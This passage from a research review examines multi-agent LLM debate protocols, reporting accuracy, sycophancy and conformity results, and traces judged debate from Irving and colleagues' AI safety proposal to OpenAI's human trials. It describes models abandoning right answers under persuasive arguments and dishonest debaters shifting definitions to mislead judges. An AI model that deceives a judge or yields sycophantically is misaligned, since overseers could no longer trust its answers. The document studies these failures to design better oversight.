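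The fall in questions without a majority looks like the most practical benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Free-form debate scored 84.2% on MedQA, or 421 of 500 questions, yet only 424 questions had a majority. If the other 76 counted as wrong, the majority must have been right on all but three of the 424. It seems more likely that the program picked an answer even without a majority, or that it failed to read some agents' answers. If it failed to read them, part of the improvement comes from answers that are easier for the program to read rather than from greater agreement.

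Accuracy did not improve in any of the three comparisons:

| Test and model | Independent vote | Free-form debate | Grounded debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen (500 questions) | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen (499 questions) | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B (100 questions) | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

Relative to the vote, the changes are −2.4, −2.4 and −6.0 points, and none is statistically significant. The closest to significance is the 2.8-point deficit against free-form debate on MedQA ($p = 0.061$). Wang and Yang do not claim that their procedure improves accuracy. Since all the differences are negative, a small loss is more plausible than an undetected gain.

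One reason may be that a form can require a ground without ensuring that the ground is true. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered MedQA questions with the lowest alignment under each procedure. In free-form debate, 11 involved an agent that adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning. Grounded debate had no such cases, but an agent that conforms can still write a claim and a ground for its new answer. Agents relied on contradictory facts in 2 cases under free-form debate and 12 under grounded debate. In one of the 12, about a patient in shock from blood loss, two agents wrote that resistance in the blood vessels falls, when it rises. Both then corrected themselves within the same response. The required form had made the mistake easy to see, but Wang and Yang do not attribute the correction to another agent's stance.

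### Rules about changing an answer

The Grounded Debate Protocol lets an agent change its answer only if it finds a specific factual error in its own reasoning or another agent offers a more compelling medical ground. *Free-MAD* (2025) uses a stricter prompt, which warns agents that some of the others may be malicious. Agents must identify the exact type of error in the others' reasoning and check their own for similar mistakes. They may not cite the majority's opinion as a reason, and they must keep their own answer if they can't tell whether the others are right.

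A default of keeping one's answer protects an agent that is right and outnumbered, but it also leaves an agent with a wrong answer when it can't find its mistake. That agent would often do better to follow the majority, at least when most of the others are usually right. The default therefore makes most sense for agents that make different mistakes from one another and can recognise a sound argument.

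*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested a related rule called Reflect-Critique-Refine. Each agent first looks for errors in its own reasoning, then criticises the reasoning of two others, then updates its answer. If the answer changes, the explanation must include at least one step that no agent has written before.

On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of a grade-school maths test, this cut the average rate of sycophancy from 0.28 to 0.13. It also raised accuracy:

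| GSM-Plus accuracy | One agent | Ordinary debate | Reflect-Critique-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 45.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 68.6% | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| Llama-8B | 55.6% | 57.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 75.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues report average gains over ordinary debate, across all eight models, of 3.7 points on GSM-Plus, 1.9 on the original maths test and 0.7 on science questions, though the individual results they publish for GSM-Plus average 3.4 rather than the reported 3.7. Small models account for most of the improvement. On the original maths test, Qwen-1.5B gained 9.3 points, while the other seven models averaged a gain of 0.8 and one of them, GPT-4o, lost 0.7.

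This is more favourable to required criticism than the medical results, but it's hard to say which requirement helped. An agent can look for errors in its own work without an opponent, and self-correction alone did well in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment. The longer prompt may also have led agents to write out more of their working. Srivastava and colleagues compared the new prompt with ordinary debate and with a single agent, but not with a majority vote or with agents that criticise only themselves.

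Requiring a new step is also a strange test of whether a change is justified. Suppose the agent that answered 160 minutes has explained everything correctly. An agent persuaded by that explanation has nothing to add but must still add something, while an agent that has simply given in can satisfy the rule with a new but irrelevant calculation. The rule probably discourages copying, but following it doesn't show whether an agent was persuaded or just copied the answer.

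### Comments addressed to a particular agent

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a clearer case that requiring agents to engage with each other's reasoning can improve accuracy. In its procedure, TrueMAD, agents share their answers as usual, and each agent writes a separate comment on every other agent's reasoning before anyone revises. A comment can support, rebut or refine the reasoning, or ask a question about it, so agents must engage but don't have to disagree. Recipients are free to ignore the comments.

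They tested four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B over five rounds on questions from AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and TruthfulQA (a benchmark on common misconceptions). One control arm used the same general debate instructions but had no separate comments. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Accuracy of the final vote | AIME | GPQA Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.6% | 52.9% | 76.5% |
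| Same instructions, no comments | 30.0% | 54.7% | 76.8% |
| Comments to each agent | 34.8% | 56.7% | 78.0% |

Comments raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average over ordinary debate. The gain was 2.7 points over the arm with the same instructions, which is the fairer comparison. The average accuracy of individual agents rose by a similar amount, so the improvement didn't come only from breaking ties. Turning two-two ties into agreement on the right answer could also have raised accuracy, because the vote required a strict majority of the four agents. Adding comments also raised accuracy by 4.1 points in another form of debate, in which agents reason in different ways.

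The comments more than triple the number of messages. Four agents write 20 responses over five rounds, and the 12 comments before each of the four revisions add 48 messages, for a total of 68. Bao and colleagues report that further experiments controlling for the number of calls also support the method. The main comparison does not control for this, and it does not include an independent vote among a larger number of agents.

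The procedure also may not give a minority a better hearing. If one agent of four is right, it writes three of the 12 comments, and each wrong agent receives one comment from it and two from other wrong agents. This is the same balance as in ordinary debate. If the right agent does better, it must be because a comment on a specific mistake is more useful than a general solution, or because wrong agents struggle to find fault with a correct solution.

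### Disagreement on demand

An early way to force engagement was to tell agents to disagree. Liang and colleagues proposed a debate of this kind in 2023, with two agents and a judge. According to Srivastava and colleagues, it was meant to prevent "degeneration of thought", in which a single agent quickly settles on one line of reasoning and stops considering others. An agent that has to object keeps the alternatives open, as a devil's advocate does in a human group. It is hard to decide how much opposition to require, because an agent that always objects will also object to correct answers.

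Yao and colleagues used prompts to set each agent's agreeableness on an eight-point scale, and found that teams did worst when every debater was highly agreeable and best when they included both agreeable and disagreeable agents. A debate needs some agents to challenge wrong answers and others to accept the corrections.

Requiring agents to oppose each other may change what they write more than what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents discussed 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. With friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the team, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile instructions. But across all the two-agent debates, agents switched options in only about 4% to 5% of turns.

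The agents' stated stance was closely linked to whether they switched. After a peer expressed mild disagreement, agents that replied with strong agreement switched options in at least 55% of cases, while those that replied with mild disagreement switched in at most 3.1%. Each agent wrote its stance and its answer at the same time, so these figures don't show that writing "disagree" makes an agent stick to its answer. The agent may have decided on its answer first and then labelled its reply to match, in which case a required stance mostly records a decision the agent would have made anyway.

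Arguments can still have a small effect that the final answer doesn't show. When both agents kept disagreeing, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually went from completely agreeing with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it. None of these questions has a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether being more open to persuasion would be an improvement.

### When good arguments support wrong answers

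Requiring agents to answer opposing arguments exposes those with right answers to the best available arguments for wrong ones. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured the harm such arguments can do. They instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the same model the question without the argument. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. They did not insist or apply social pressure, and noted only that the reasoning supported another choice. In a second version, they also told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

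| Model | Right answers abandoned | When told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The questions came from 57 school and university subjects, and the models ran with their reasoning modes turned off. Ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective on average than one-sentence arguments. In a further test, where other models wrote the arguments, 77% of the variation in results was explained by which model was challenged and 12% by which model wrote the argument. An agent's ability to resist a bad argument therefore seems to matter much more than its opponent's skill.

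If 80% of the agents in a debate started with the right answer and abandoned it as often as GPT-5.1 did in this test, 94% of the agents that started wrong would have to switch to the right answer for accuracy not to fall. The test is harsher than a debate, though, because every challenge argued for a wrong option, whereas in a debate many agents with the right answer would meet others who agree with them. Llama-3.1-8B gave up nearly all its right answers in the test but lost only a few points in Choi and colleagues' debates. Predicting the effect of a rule would also require knowing how often good arguments correct wrong answers, which the test doesn't measure.

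How a procedure presents an argument may also matter. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kim and Khashabi in which models often gave in to a counterargument in conversation, even though they could pick the right response when they saw both responses side by side. This suggests asking an agent to compare the two arguments before replying, rather than only showing it the opposing one.

### Answering the strongest point

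A rule that an agent must answer an opposing argument still lets it choose an easy point to answer. In the download question, an agent whose answer is 120 could respond to the argument for 160 by agreeing that the restart takes 20 minutes. This reply would satisfy the rule without addressing the only step in dispute. The strictest form of the rule would require the agent to explain what happens to the first 80 GB.

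*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) requires debaters to address every major opposing argument and treats any they drop as conceded. Wang and Yang are less consistent, describing a stance at one point as a response to a specific claim and at another as a response to every claim. Having to answer every argument makes it harder for agents to evade the main point, but under a length limit it also leaves them less space to address that point properly.

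If a rule requires agents to answer the strongest opposing point, someone has to decide which point that is. A prompt in *When and Why does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) leaves the decision to the replying agent, which must find its opponent's strongest correct point and either accept it or limit its scope. That agent has the most reason to pick a point that doesn't threaten its own answer. It may also misjudge the points unintentionally, because an agent that understood why the lost 80 GB matters would probably not have answered 120.

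The opponent could choose its best point for the other agent to answer, since it can identify what its case depends on. This works well if the opponent is right, but if it is wrong, the rule forces an agent with the right answer to respond to the opponent's most persuasive mistake.

A third party could instead choose which arguments an agent must answer. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) combines the agent's own judgement with an adjudicator's. Each agent lists the strongest known arguments against its position and rates how well it has answered them. If the adjudicator finds an opponent's criticism valid, the agent must add it to the list and may not rate its answer as sufficient until it has developed a real defence. Arguments without a sufficient answer become priority targets for the opponent. This makes it harder for an agent to forget a point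 it has lost, but it relies on the adjudicator to recognise valid criticism, which may be as hard as answering the question. Writing down the case against themselves may also make agents easier to sway, since the models in the flipping experiment were more easily swayed by arguments they believed to be their own.

An argument's strength can also be measured by how many models it persuades. Nikeghbal and colleagues pooled arguments written by different models and selected, for each question, the one that made the most models abandon the right answer. This raised the flip rate by up to 23.6 points compared with using a model's own arguments. Every argument in the pool supports a wrong answer, so the most persuasive one is also the most misleading. An adjudicator that picks whichever argument seems most convincing could likewise choose a misleading one.

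A search found no experiment that compares answering the strongest opposing point with answering any opposing point, although one may exist. Such an experiment could have the same agents debate the same questions with the same length limits, and vary only how the point each agent must answer is chosen: by the agent itself, by its opponent, by a third model or at random. It should count wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned separately, because a rule that made agents give arguments more weight could increase both.

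## Procedure against the strength of the models

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) provide the main evidence that the rules of a debate matter little. They changed six features one at a time and concluded that success depends mainly on the agents' reasoning ability and diversity, while structural settings add little. But they kept most of the structure the same in every condition.

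### One puzzle, one character at a time

The agents solved Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles, in which a knight always tells the truth, a knave always lies and a spy may do either. An agent has to work out each character's role from what the characters say and a hint that is always true. In one puzzle with four characters, the hint is that there is exactly one spy.

- Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role.
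- Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth.
- Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth.
- Peter says that exactly one of two claims is true: that the number of knaves is even, and that the number of liars among the other three is odd.

Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so either both tell the truth or both lie, and Olivia is lying in either case. Suppose Rachel and Violet both lie. Then they have different roles, so one is the spy and the other a knave, and Olivia is a second knave. Peter must then be a knight or a knave, but both lead to a contradiction. If he is a knight, both his claims are true, which makes his statement false. If he is a knave, only the second claim is true, which makes his statement true. So Rachel and Violet tell the truth, and since there is only one spy, both are knights. If Olivia were the spy, Peter would run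 into the same contradiction, so Olivia is the knave and Peter the spy.

Each agent first solves the whole puzzle alone. The agents then debate one character at a time, taking turns to state that character's role, name the agents they agree and disagree with, and give reasons. Each agent revises its full solution before the debate moves to the next character. At the end, a majority vote settles each role, and GPT-5 decides any role without a majority.

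In this loop, agents discussing one character are prompted not to consider the other characters' roles. This instruction seems badly suited to the task, because nobody can work out Peter's role without considering the others'. The revision step partly makes up for this, since agents are then asked for a complete solution.

### The gain from debating

| Puzzles solved completely | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
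|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Final decision | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
| Average agent, first answer | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent, after the debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |

These gains are much larger than those in most of the experiments on exam questions, and GPT-5's tie-breaking can't explain all of them, because the individual agents improved too. The martingale model rules out such an improvement among identical agents, but not in a team where a strong agent keeps its answer while weaker ones change theirs.

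The first vote did worse than the average agent, which suggests that right solutions usually came from a single member of the team. The figures allow a rough calculation, assuming that they cover teams of three, as the percentages suggest. At six characters, the agents produced $3 \times 0.271 = 0.81$ right solutions per puzzle. Two agents with the right solution would have carried the vote, so this happened in at most 6% of puzzles. The share of puzzles that at least one agent had already solved was therefore at least

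$$0.81 - 2 \times 0.06 = 0.69.$$

The same calculation gives at least 71% for four characters and 61% for eight, so much of the gain could come from one agent's solution spreading to the others. With six or eight characters, at least one agent was right at the start more often than the final decision was right. If most of those early correct solutions came from the strongest agent, that agent would have done better alone than the group did.

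The experiment also has no condition in which agents revise without seeing each other's answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, revising alone produced large gains on maths problems. With eight characters, each agent answers once at the start, twice per character and once at the end, so its final answer takes 18 calls and its first takes one. The first answer also has to list the roles before a short explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning has to answer before writing out any working.

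Other studies that compare debate with private revision disagree about how much the exchange adds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports limited gains in majority accuracy after three rounds of debate, and more unanimous errors than after private reflection. But Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, found that when models in reasoning mode started from the same first answers in both conditions, debate ended with more right answers than private revision. The gains on the puzzles may well include a real benefit from discussion, but the before-and-after figures can't show how large it is.

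### The six factors

The default team had a strong model (GPT-5 nano), a medium one (Qwen Turbo) and a weak one (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Wu and colleagues tested each configuration on 100 puzzles.

| Factor | Default | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Three agents | A fourth agent, the strongest |
| Composition | Strong, medium and weak | Five other teams, including three copies of one strong or one weak model |
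| Confidence | Hidden | Agents see each other's self-rated confidence |
| Order | A fixed order of characters | Agents agree on the order of characters |
| Depth | One pass through the characters | Two passes |
| Difficulty | All levels | Comparison of puzzles of different sizes |

They then ran a regression on 745 observations to predict the share of characters whose roles the team identified correctly in the end. The coefficients below are in percentage points, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

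| Difference between debates | Change in final accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First answers 10 points more accurate | +6.0 | +4.0 to +8.0 |
| One more agent | +6.6 | +3.9 to +9.3 |
| No clear majority at the start | +8.5 | +4.6 to +12.4 |
| Fixed order of characters | +3.5 | −0.2 to +7.2 |
| Visible confidence | +2.3 | −1.0 to +5.6 |
| Second pass | +1.9 | −1.0 to +4.8 |

The first three are statistically significant and the last three are not, and the claim that structure matters little rests on this difference. However, the accuracy of first answers would predict final accuracy under almost any procedure. If agents never communicated, final accuracy would equal the accuracy of first answers, and the first row would read +10. A strong relationship between the two is therefore weak evidence about whether the rules matter.

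The effect of team size is also hard to interpret, because the added agent was the strongest one. The regression adjusts for the accuracy of first answers, but a strong agent may also argue better. A team of four can also split two against two, which sends more decisions to GPT-5. The benefit of early disagreement is easier to believe, since a team without a majority has no wrong consensus to overturn. This benefit also fits the earlier result on MuSiQue, where debate did the least harm when all three votes differed.

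The three insignificant results don't establish that the settings have no effect. The interval for a fixed order includes 6.6 points, the estimated effect of an extra agent. A second pass is a weak test of depth, because one pass through an eight-character puzzle already gives each agent eight chances to revise. The confidence setting showed agents only the raw scores that their peers gave themselves. A null result for raw scores doesn't contradict Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary debate lacks calibrated confidence, meaning scores that match how often an agent is right.

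"Debate order" in this experiment means the order in which agents discuss the characters, not which agent writes first, so the result is not evidence against an effect of speaking order. In every condition, the agents discussed the characters one at a time and were told to give reasons for agreeing and disagreeing, which resembles a required stance, so the experiment can't measure the effect of either. Wu and colleagues tested small adjustments to a procedure that already had a lot of structure. A further experiment could test whether that structure matters by letting the same agents exchange whole solutions freely, with the same number of calls.

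The evidence that strong models do better is more convincing, but this is expected because they also do better alone. Three strong agents beat three weak ones at every level of difficulty. A team of different strong models did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5 nano. Wu and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the mixed team also contained GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may be better at these puzzles.

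The effect of a rule may also depend on how strong the models are. In the legal debates by Nguyen and colleagues, consensus tended to work better for larger models and voting for smaller ones. A regression that estimates one average effect for each rule could miss this, because a rule that helps strong teams and hurts weak ones could show little effect on average. Wu and colleagues also report that order, depth and visible confidence make a negligible difference to weak teams, but the design they describe varies those settings only for the default mixed team.

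### Leaving a wrong majority

Wu and colleagues used the debate transcripts to record whether each agent was in the majority, and whether it was right, before each discussion of a character. Agents that started in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. When agents started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the default team, in only 3.6%.

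The last figure measures how rarely agents that were wrong from the start recovered. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgements to conform.

A lone agent with the right answer may have little chance of persuading such a majority. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

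Wu and colleagues also estimated how each kind of change related to a puzzle's final accuracy. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps estimates stable when the predictors overlap. Moves from a wrong majority to the right answer were fairly rare but had the largest positive weight, which grew with puzzle size.

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. If two of three agents have a role wrong and one of them corrects it, the vote changes from wrong to right, but if only one agent has it wrong, its correction doesn't change the vote. Reversals of wrong majorities would therefore be strongly related to final accuracy whatever caused them.

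A second analysis has a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound the agents' reasons were. Agents that followed highly rated reasons ended with the right answer over 90% of the time, while agents that behaved irrationally mostly stayed below 55%. But DeepSeek-R1 saw the correct solution and was told to give the top rating only to agents that also behaved correctly. The rating therefore partly measures whether the agent was right, which builds in a link with accuracy.

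### From a correlation to a rule

The transcripts don't show that a rule encouraging agents to leave wrong majorities would work. An agent that can find the mistake in a puzzle is more likely both to leave a wrong majority and to do well on the rest of the puzzle. Telling a weaker agent to leave would not make it able to find the mistake.

Nor can agents see which majorities are wrong. He and colleagues had three different models debate 1,754 questions, and 686 debates ended two against one. The minority was right in 25.5% of those. They compared several ways of deciding when to overturn the majority:

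| Method | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The count assumes that one side was right in every split debate, which is unlikely, so the losses are probably overstated. The classifier's gain may be overstated too, because He and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same predictions they used to score it. Still, the classifier's results show that transcripts contain useful clues, such as how much support each side's reasoning received. Those clues could lose their value under a new rule. For example, if a procedure required minorities to persist, wrong minorities would persist more often too.

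Counting only one kind of change can also lead to the wrong rule. Li and colleagues examined 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one model, and found 253 in which a right majority became wrong. Keeping the first majority every time would have prevented 251 of these losses but also cancelled 804 corrections. Both losses and corrections followed early disagreement. The total number of revisions is also a poor guide to whether they help or hurt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its right majorities and Sonnet 2.2%.

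Transcripts also don't show whether another agent caused a change. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* classifies 1,923 changes as self-reflection, of which 727 went from wrong to right. Of the changes it classifies as strict conformity, 349 went from wrong to right. If many changes would have happened anyway, a rule that gives peers more influence may do little to increase them.

To learn what a rule would do, researchers have to impose it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, come close by changing a behaviour directly. Their agents held different clues, and only the combined clues revealed the answer. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its dissent with probability $c$. If it does, it also adopts the majority answer privately with probability $a$. The net correction rate $\gamma$ measures how much more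 often visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. A small, correct minority grows only if

$$(1-c)\gamma > ca, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

For instance, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, agents can hide their dissent up to about 55% of the time before the minority starts to shrink.

Across models and instructions, discussion helped less as $c$ rose above this threshold. When Mansuri and colleagues fixed $c$ so that agents always hid their dissent, the gain from discussion almost disappeared, which supports a causal effect. Making agents never hide dissent helped only GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private, so the rule had little effect on them. GPT-4o mini also gained more from discussion than stronger reasoning models did, partly because it shared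 more of the decisive clues. A model's strength may therefore predict a team's final accuracy without predicting how much the team gains from discussion.

Some instructions do not even produce the intended behaviour. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, telling agents to maximise a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases increased it.

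Other instructions affect how a model responds both to peers who are wrong and to peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 models scripted claims that several peers unanimously supported an answer. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when the peers were wrong, and how often it adopted a right answer after getting the question wrong alone. The table gives changes in percentage points on MMLU, compared with no special instruction.

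| Instruction | Keeps right answers | Adopts right answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Reflection", the strongest earlier method | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change only for a reason you can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason first, on subjects where models can derive the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason first, on subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The condition in the second row resembles the rules that require agents to justify a change of answer. It made models more resistant to wrong peers, but it reduced their openness to right ones by more than twice as much. Having models reason first improved both resistance and openness in subjects where they could work out the answer themselves. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing a similar pattern across benchmarks, and the peers in their experiment never replied, so the result still needs testing in a live debate.

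Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles would suit such a test, because an agent can derive every role from the statements. A rule could require each agent to derive the disputed role again before it reads the others' reasons, but the benefit of this rule would probably depend on the model. On GPQA, where the models seldom completed a correct derivation, reasoning first made them less likely to accept right answers. Weak agents that fail most of the puzzles may have the same problem.

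## How rules for debates before a judge were devised

In a solver debate, the agents have to recognise the right answer themselves. Judged debate is meant for cases where the agents may know far more than the judge, who must decide which of them to believe. Researchers developed its rules partly by proving theorems about ideal players and partly by watching people try to cheat.

### Following a single line of argument

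Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with few rules. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

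In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have thought the matter settled after any of these statements, so the debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice loses even if she switches to Hawaii, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska.

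The agents follow one path through the tree of possible arguments rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. If both always pick their best reply, the end of that path shows whose answer was better. An agent therefore needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. If the agents had to answer every claim, the debate would branch at each step and soon become too long to judge.

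### How the rules produce the theoretical result

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate how much such a debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They assumed that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

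Working alone on a question $q$, the judge can settle only problems in the class P, which a polynomial-time program can solve. If Alice may supply an argument $x$, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. An example is a timetable that has to satisfy a long list of constraints. Now let Bob reply with an argument $y$, chosen to make the judge reject Alice's answer. Alice can win only if some argument of hers survives every possible reply:

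$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Each further alternation between the agents adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the judge decide problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

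Each part of the formula depends on a rule. The "for all" comes from Bob wanting Alice to lose. If both agents wanted the judge to say yes, the "for all" would become a second "there is", and the pair could prove no more than one agent with a longer argument. Bob's reply can depend on $x$ because he reads Alice's argument before he writes. The limit on rounds sets the number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". For ideal players, the rules therefore largely determine what a debate can settle.

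Theorists believe, but have not proved, that each level contains problems that the level below it does not. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because real agents won't play perfectly and a human judge is not a reliable program.

A short debate can check a long calculation, such as a count of primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 halvings leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Bob always wins against a false total if he knows at every step which half contains the error.

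### Making the liar commit

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two search programs could see the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel to the judge. The first argued for the right digit and the second tried to mislead the judge. In one version the second program had to name a wrong digit before the game began, while in the other it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

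| Pixels revealed | Liar names a digit in advance | Honest player wins when it moves first | Honest player wins when it moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Averaged over the two orders, the naming rule raised the honest player's success by 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 points with six. It did so by preventing the liar from changing its answer in response to the honest player's pixels. A poor choice of digit by the liar doesn't explain the gain, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if it won any of them. The rule also cut the advantage of moving second from between 14 and 17 points to about three, so the effect of move order depended on the naming rule.

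This comparison changes little besides one rule, and the effect is large. However, the players could use the judge itself to search through possible games, and neither could lie about a pixel, whereas people arguing in words have many more ways to mislead.

### The OpenAI trials

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people served as both debaters and judges. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

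The first debates were informal, with debaters alternating statements of up to 350 characters. They did not work reliably, even with capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then added a question of their own to take control of the discussion. Other debaters ignored questions or repeated their most persuasive point in new words. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

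A dishonest debater could also do well by choosing how to break the problem down. A misleading breakdown could lead to the wrong answer even if every later claim was true. An honest debater who only attacked the breakdown did worse than one who also built their own case. The researchers therefore had both debaters write at the same time, each making their own case and attacking the other's.

To stop debaters from changing the subject, they divided the debate into rounds that narrow it to one disputed claim:

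1. Each debater supports a position with two to four subclaims, in at most 250 characters including the position itself.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or challenges the objections to their own argument. An accepted objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a depth limit, the judge decides the last round. Its winner wins the whole debate.

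The rules didn't specify who should choose the objection in step 4. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose. They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A judge could then accept any claim both debaters agreed on, and look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments.

The researchers' own illustration is a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight.

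| Round | Dishonest claim | Honest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

By the last round, the judge has to examine only a handful of numbers. But the word "between" is ambiguous, and the dishonest debater can exploit that. The number 5 could belong to the lower range, which then contains three primes (2, 3 and 5), or to the upper range, which then contains two (5 and 7). A total of five primes counts it twice. The dishonest debater can say that the upper range includes 5 if the honest debater challenges the count for that range, and that it excludes 5 if the honest debater objects that the ranges overlap.

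### Questioning an earlier copy

Narrowing the debate made shifting definitions a bigger problem, because a short claim is often ambiguous out of context. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, one side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the total displacement of ice and air increased, and it does not. This was hard to explain in 250 characters, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

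The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the rules require saving a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since challenged, so it can't choose whichever meaning suits the dispute. In the prime debate, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10, which makes the claim of two primes false. If it had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the overlap instead. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction.

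A program can copy a language model debater as it was earlier in the debate by calling the model again without the later messages. People can't be copied, so the researchers had human debaters replay the debate from an earlier point if an answer surprised the opponent, which relies on good faith. They also proposed asking a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate, but had not tested this.

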